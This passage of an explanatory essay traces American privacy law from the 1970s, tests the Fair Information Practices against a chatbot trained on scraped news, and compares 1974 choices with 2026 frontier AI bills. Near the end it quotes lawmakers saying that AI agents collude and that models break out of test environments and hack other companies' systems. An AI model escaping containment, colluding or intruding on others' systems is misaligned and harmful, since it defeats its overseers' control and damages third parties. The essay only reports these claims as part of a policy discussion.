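The government can also get personal data from companies, and the Supreme Court made this easier in the 1970s. In *Donaldson v. United States* (1971), a taxpayer tried to stop the IRS from obtaining a company's records of its dealings with him. The Court found no constitutional issue because the records belonged to the company. In 1973 it held that a woman could not use her right against self-incrimination to protect tax records she had given her accountant. In 1975 it allowed the IRS to make a bank help identify an unknown customer whose transactions looked suspicious.

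Jones discussed a later ruling of this kind in an interview summarized in Future Hindsight's *The Ethics of Big Data* (2019). The Supreme Court had decided that police need a warrant to listen to a telephone call but not to collect the numbers a person dials. According to the summary, that precedent opened the way to collecting vast amounts of data about people on the internet. The court that oversees American intelligence surveillance later decided that collecting such records on millions of people raised no different legal question from collecting them on one. Jones thought that scale did make a difference, because one dialed number reveals little but everybody's numbers over several years show who knows whom.

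In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for extended records of a mobile phone's location, but agencies can still buy much personal data from companies. Leaving companies out of the Privacy Act therefore also weakened its protection against the government, as the ACLU's testimony about bank records had suggested it might.

### Were people afraid only of the state?

This history is hard to reconcile with Wiggins's remark to Hendrix that people in the 1970s worried about the state, not companies, having their data. According to Tarnoff, the book Wiggins wrote with Jones describes Ervin's bill as covering corporate databases and Congress as discussing the harm automated decisions could do to less powerful groups.

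Americans were worried about companies. One in three told a Harris poll in 1970 that they were personally concerned about invasions of privacy, and their most common complaints were about organizations collecting personal data, according to Creative Computing's *How Much Privacy Should You Have?* (1976). Even Nixon, in a 1974 speech quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, named bankers, employers and credit agencies among those who held large amounts of personal data. People also had reason to fear government and companies together, since private employers and landlords often used records that the police had created. Representative Don Edwards, a former FBI agent, warned that arrest records were marking people as bad risks for jobs, credit and housing.

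Wiggins's remark explains the law better than it describes public opinion. Congress had detailed evidence of government abuse, and most members could agree to restrain federal agencies, but many were much less willing to regulate business. For some senators, fear of the state was a reason to leave companies alone. History News Network recounts that they thought a government commission investigating a company's files would be as bad as the Army's surveillance.

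### A missed opportunity

Jones and Wiggins regard the final Act as a failure with lasting consequences. In a passage that Tarnoff quotes, they write that after Congress declined to protect data held outside government, the free use and abuse of that data "came to seem a natural state of affairs". People stopped seeing it as the result of a political choice that they could change.

Tarnoff accepts that companies' freedom to use data was not inevitable, but he thinks the book makes history look too easy to change. People make choices under economic and political constraints, and he wants more about how capitalism and American power shaped the growth of data processing. His concern is partly practical, since a reader who sees the past as a series of free choices may underestimate what it would take to choose differently now.

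Jones and Wiggins's best reply in their own words is what Jones told Hendrix about ChatGPT seven months before the review. He said that the kind of company able to pay for it was a product of American corporate law, not "a sort of truth of nature." His account therefore includes economic structure, but he regards it as something people made through law and politics and could remake.

Europe offers some support for this view. Sweden in 1973 and West Germany in 1977, both capitalist economies, passed data protection laws that covered companies. Zang argues that the American hearings helped inspire the European laws of that decade. But Jones's reply does not fully answer Tarnoff's practical point. Ervin had the advantages of chairing the committee that handled his own bill and of working during the Watergate scandal, yet within about three months of the hearings the bill had lost both its coverage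 of companies and its regulator. A reformer with fewer advantages would need much more organized support.

The 1974 Act did not by itself settle whether privacy rules would cover companies. In the next Congress, members tried to extend similar rules to them. The temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission's 1977 report, *Personal Privacy in an Information Society*, had chapters on credit, insurance, employment and mailing lists, but it favored mostly separate standards for each industry, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2000), a free-market think tank. According to AFT's *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age*, the decisive turn came in these later years, when business interests promoted self-regulation and weak procedural safeguards. Congress passed narrower laws, including one in 1996 that limits how health care companies use patients'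 information, but no general privacy law for business.

Westin had warned at the 1974 hearings that once organizations had built large data systems without safeguards, changing them would be extremely expensive, and the public might depend on them too much to risk any interruption. He was urging Congress to act on government records and advising it not to regulate every private file, but his warning applied just as well to companies. By the 2000s, some of the largest companies had built their whole business on personal data, and they had far more to lose from a law like Ervin's than the credit card company did in 1974.

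## What the two authors draw from this history for AI regulation

Jones and Wiggins have discussed AI regulation mostly in interviews from 2023, the year their book came out. They argued that people still have choices about AI, but they did not propose a statute. Jones used the privacy law of the 1970s to show how people forget that such choices exist.

He did so in Future Hindsight's *People Power and AI* (2023), a podcast interview from that May. People often say that technology moves faster than law, and Jones agreed. But they then assume that the technology determines what the new law must be, and he said "That is not true at all." His comparison was with the car, which a country can adopt without having to "cut a highway across the Bronx and destroy communities". Keeping corporate data out of strict privacy law was a decision of the same kind, he said, though it now looks immutable.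 He made a similar point in March 2026, in *Matthew Jones Studies the History of Data, Surveillance, and AI* (Bordonaro, 2026): "the internet and generative AI don't produce that law." (He was talking about surveillance by the government this time.)

In their book, Wiggins and Jones write that "ads based on mass surveillance are not necessary elements of our society" and that nobody has to let an algorithm make a decision just because it can.

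This argument answers the excuse that nothing can be done, but legislators still have to work out what to do. Technology also limits the choice more than Jones's remarks suggest, because it affects which rules a company can obey.

### Power without a matching check

Wiggins's main lesson was that power over data had moved from the federal government to companies, but the safeguards of the 1970s had not been extended to them. He told Future Hindsight that "there is no corresponding check or balance". People had instead hoped that companies would act ethically, but the big technology companies were disbanding their AI ethics teams.

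Jones and Wiggins contrast technology companies with medical research. In 1972, newspapers revealed that government researchers had spent 40 years studying syphilis in Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, while denying them treatment. Congress set up a commission, and its Belmont Report of 1978 named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles of ethical research. Jones told Hendrix that the principles had force because they came with a procedure. Scientists with federal funding had to submit experiments on people to a review that many found annoying. Technology companies had neither clear principles nor such a procedure.

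Wiggins's phrase "no corresponding check" is an exaggeration. A federal law has regulated credit bureaus since 1970, and he told Hendrix that several states were adopting rules like Europe's. But no general federal law covered companies the way the Privacy Act covers federal agencies.

Jones had also named lax privacy protection as one of the conditions that made ChatGPT possible. Other historians have since made a similar argument to Congress. In a handout for a congressional briefing by Sarah Igo, Aaron Mendon-Plasek and Rebecca Slayton, the American Historical Association (2025) traces today's AI to machine learning on vast amounts of data from the internet, which became commercial in the 1990s with little privacy protection. It concludes that current threats to privacy are "largely enabled by explicit choices to forego privacy protections".

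Europe is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Its data protection law has covered companies since well before ChatGPT, yet Europeans use the same chatbots, and a French company, Mistral, trains its own. A stronger American law in 1974 would probably have changed the data that companies used and what they paid for it, but it is much less clear that such a law would have stopped them from building chatbots.

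Jones and Wiggins both looked beyond Congress for people who might change things now. Jones said that much of the most important work was happening in cities and states, for example on facial recognition. He expected progress to come from odd alliances, such as civil rights leaders joining some companies against the government and other companies, even if the partners disliked working together. Wiggins also pointed to employees who walk out or blow the whistle. He thought that laws change slowly but that what people regard as acceptable can change fast.

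### A chatbot under the five rules

How much would the HEW committee's Fair Information Practices help with a chatbot? Suppose a landlord sued a woman over unpaid rent, and a local newspaper reported the lawsuit on its website but never reported that she won. Years later, an AI company copies the article, along with billions of other web pages, and trains a chatbot on them.

Wiggins explained that training means fitting a mathematical function to text until it can predict the next word from the hundreds of words before it. The company ends up with an archive of copied pages and a model, which is an enormous set of numbers. No particular number in the model corresponds to the woman, but if a new landlord asks the chatbot about her, it may still mention the lawsuit.

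| Rule | Archive of copied pages | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No secret record systems | Can be met | Can be met |
| People can see their records | Partly | There is no record to show |
| No new use without consent | Fails | Fails |
| People can correct their records | Can be met | Only by working around the error |
| Reliable data and precautions against misuse | Partly | Partly |

The company could easily follow the first rule by publishing a list of the websites it copied, the kinds of personal data they contain and what it does with that data. The woman would then know that the newspaper was on the list, but not that the archive contained an article about her.

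The second is harder because the archive is not organized by person. A search for her name would also return pages about other women with the same name, and would miss pages that describe her without naming her. To identify the pages about her, the company would have to ask her for more information and create a new file on her. She could ask the chatbot what it knows about her, but its answers would depend on how she worded the question and might include things that are not on any page.

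The company does not meet the third rule at all. The newspaper published the article to inform its readers, and training a chatbot is a new use. The company has never dealt with the woman and has no practical way to ask for her consent, or that of the millions of other people in its training data. It could buy a license from the newspaper, but the newspaper cannot consent for her. The company might answer that anyone may read a published article, and that the committee was thinking of organizations that keep records on people. That is a fair defense of reading the article, but a weaker defense of keeping a copy and selling a product made from it.

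The same rule works better when a company trains AI on its own customers' data. An email provider, for example, knows who its users are and can ask their permission. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024), a Stanford white paper, points out that modern laws based on the Fair Information Practices already limit how far companies can reuse such data for AI.

The company can easily correct the archive by deleting the article or attaching a note saying that the woman won. But this does not change a model already trained on the article, and retraining a large model to fix one article would be far too expensive. The company could instead block answers about her, or make the chatbot check current web pages before it answers. Blocking would hide the mistake without correcting it, and the landlord who has already seen it would not learn that it was wrong.

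The fifth rule requires data to be reliable enough for their intended use, but a chatbot has no single intended use. Data good enough for writing a birthday poem may be much too poor for choosing tenants. The company can still take precautions, such as removing phone numbers and identity numbers before training. Wiggins described this kind of risk to Hendrix, saying that such a system could regurgitate personally identifiable information.

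So the rule that fails did the most to restrict what organizations could do with data. Companies would have to stop scraping pages about people if Congress enforced it literally, but if Congress dropped it, the other four rules would let them continue as long as they gave better notices.

King and Meinhardt think the weakness dates from the original rules, whose drafters assumed that the state had a legitimate need to collect data. Lawmakers kept this assumption when they applied later versions to business. The two researchers want companies to collect personal data only from people who have opted in. This would help the email users, but still nobody would ask the woman in the newspaper article for her consent.

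### Protection that does not depend on consent

The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that the problem is individual control itself. Their paper compares people who deal with technology companies to Franz Kafka's characters, who are powerless in a bureaucracy and often choose badly when given a choice. Hartzog explained the argument in *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2024).

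Hartzog gave three reasons why control over personal data fails. People face too many requests for consent to consider each one. Their control is also mostly an illusion, since companies offer only options they are happy with. And one person's choice affects others. His relatives keep taking DNA tests, which reveal things about him too, and photographs some people share can train facial recognition systems that companies then use on everyone.

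All three would apply to the woman even if AI companies could find her. Every company that trains a chatbot would send her requests on terms it had written, and her refusal would not cover what her neighbors had posted about her.

Solove and Hartzog would instead put obligations on companies, including duties of loyalty, like those a lawyer owes a client, and outright bans on some technologies. Hartzog compared the approach to product safety law, which does not rely on shoppers consenting to dangerous food. He still wanted room for individual choice, but thought "people should be protected no matter what they choose". When Hendrix asked who would decide what is good for society, Hartzog pointed to values that existing law protects, such as honesty and equality.

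His answer makes the proposal sound less arbitrary, but honesty and equality do not determine whether a company may copy the newspaper article. A duty of loyalty would not help the woman much either, because she is not the company's customer. She would need a direct limit on what the company may collect or its chatbot may reveal.

Hartzog's argument also challenges Wiggins's hopes about norms. Wiggins thought people had influence because they decide together what is acceptable. Hartzog thought companies could gradually get people used to almost anything, so that without firm legal limits people would eventually accept every kind of surveillance. Jones's history gives Hartzog some support. Jones told Future Hindsight how web browsers came to track people unless they opted out, and how a culture grew up around that default.

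The law professor Frank Pasquale has more confidence in individual rights, at least when a company makes a decision about someone. In *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025), he starts from the HEW report and supplements the old right to see one's data with a right to an explanation.

His example is a lender that trains a model on 500 facts about each of 100,000 borrowers, including the websites they visited, their groceries, their music playlists and their arrests. The lender then collects the same facts about Alice, who wants a loan. If she can see her data, she can find an arrest that was not hers. But even if all 500 facts are correct, she won't know whether her music counted against her unless the lender explains how it used them.

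Companies object that explanations are expensive, and some experts say complex models make them impossible. A European credit bureau has claimed its methods are trade secrets. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require lenders to disclose the data behind many algorithmic loan decisions. Pasquale replies that studies of cost only occasionally count the benefits of access, and that unions and journalists have used people's requests for their data to expose bad practices.

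His approach suits Alice better than the woman in the newspaper, because Alice could reasonably ask the landlord why he turned her down. The chatbot's developer made no decision about the other woman, and might not know that anyone had asked the chatbot about her.

### Present harms and loss of control

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, had just left Google to speak freely about the danger of AI gaining power over people. Asked about this danger on Future Hindsight, Wiggins said AI was unlikely to dominate humans in our lifetime, because humans create, deploy and maintain it. He was more concerned about algorithms that were already increasing inequality and that people could not understand or challenge. Jones worried that the public was "talking about the wrong things a lot of the time", but he also said debate would be richer with both kinds of criticism.

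That October, Jones was one of four historians at a briefing for the Senate. The handout, the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, dismisses existential threats as "unfounded science fiction" and emphasizes bias, misinformation and imbalances of power. It was a joint document, so Jones might not have put it so strongly himself.

Events since then have weakened this position. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the debate in Washington changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. For months before that, Trump administration officials had dismissed AI's national security risks. In September, Schiff warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". In November,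 Representative Sara Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

None of this amounts to AI dominating people. But Wiggins's reason for thinking that danger remote, that people create and maintain AI systems, is now less convincing, because people also created and maintained these systems and still did not keep them under control. Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. A company whose systems an AI agent has broken into has already been harmed, and better rules on bias or privacy would not have prevented it.

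Wiggins and Jones's claim about attention is better supported. Applicants like Alice still need a way to challenge a lender's model, and Congress's main AI proposals in late 2026 are about the most advanced systems. Jones is still interested in more ordinary effects. The course he was teaching in March 2026 treated generative AI as a question of labor, knowledge and practice, according to Bordonaro.

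### The choices of 1974 and the bills of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three of those proposals as serious attempts to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Jacobs and two colleagues. None is law. Jones and Wiggins gave their 2023 interviews before these bills existed, and the comparison with 1974 that follows is not theirs.

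| | Privacy Act of 1974 | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Federal agencies and some contractors | Frontier AI developers | Frontier AI developers | Frontier AI developers |
| Who checks compliance | Mostly the agencies, and individuals who sue | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
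| Power to stop a violation | Courts, in a few situations | A regulator can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | A regulator must approve each model before release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Stronger state laws | Mostly unaffected | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The new bills would restrain companies through the kind of regulator that Congress took out of Ervin's bill. The SAFE AI draft, which goes furthest, would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties and let the Commerce Department's AI center set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think the center could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

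The number of databanks was one of the best arguments against a central regulator in the 1970s, but it has little force against a law for frontier developers. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, aimed it at a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Licensing a few developers, as the MONITOR Act would, is much more practical than licensing every databank. However, it would not cover a lender or landlord who uses AI badly.

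Passing regulation also looks politically easier now. Companies fought Ervin's bill, but the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation", according to Schiff. Their support may not last once they see the details.

The way federal proposals have treated state AI laws supports Jones's advice to look beyond Congress. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have overridden a wide range of these laws. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet but thought this provision made it harmful on balance. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the draft, and the sponsors narrowed the provision to catastrophic risks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge then endorsed the bill. By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws. Jacobs calls hers "a floor – not a ceiling", similar to how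 the HEW committee described its own safeguards.

This may have reduced Republican support. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the July bill and wanted uniform national standards, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI draft has one Republican backer. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. By comparison, federal agencies had about nine months to prepare for the Privacy Act, and computers were then changing much more slowly than AI is now.

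The analogy fails because the Privacy Act covers records about people and gives rights to the person in the record, while the 2026 bills mainly regulate what models can do. A model could learn to break into computer networks from technical manuals that contain no personal data, and a right to see or correct a file would not reduce that risk. A developer could also pass every safety test in these bills with the article about the woman's lawsuit still in its archive. Any right to have the article removed would have to come from privacy law, which for most companies in the United States still means state law.
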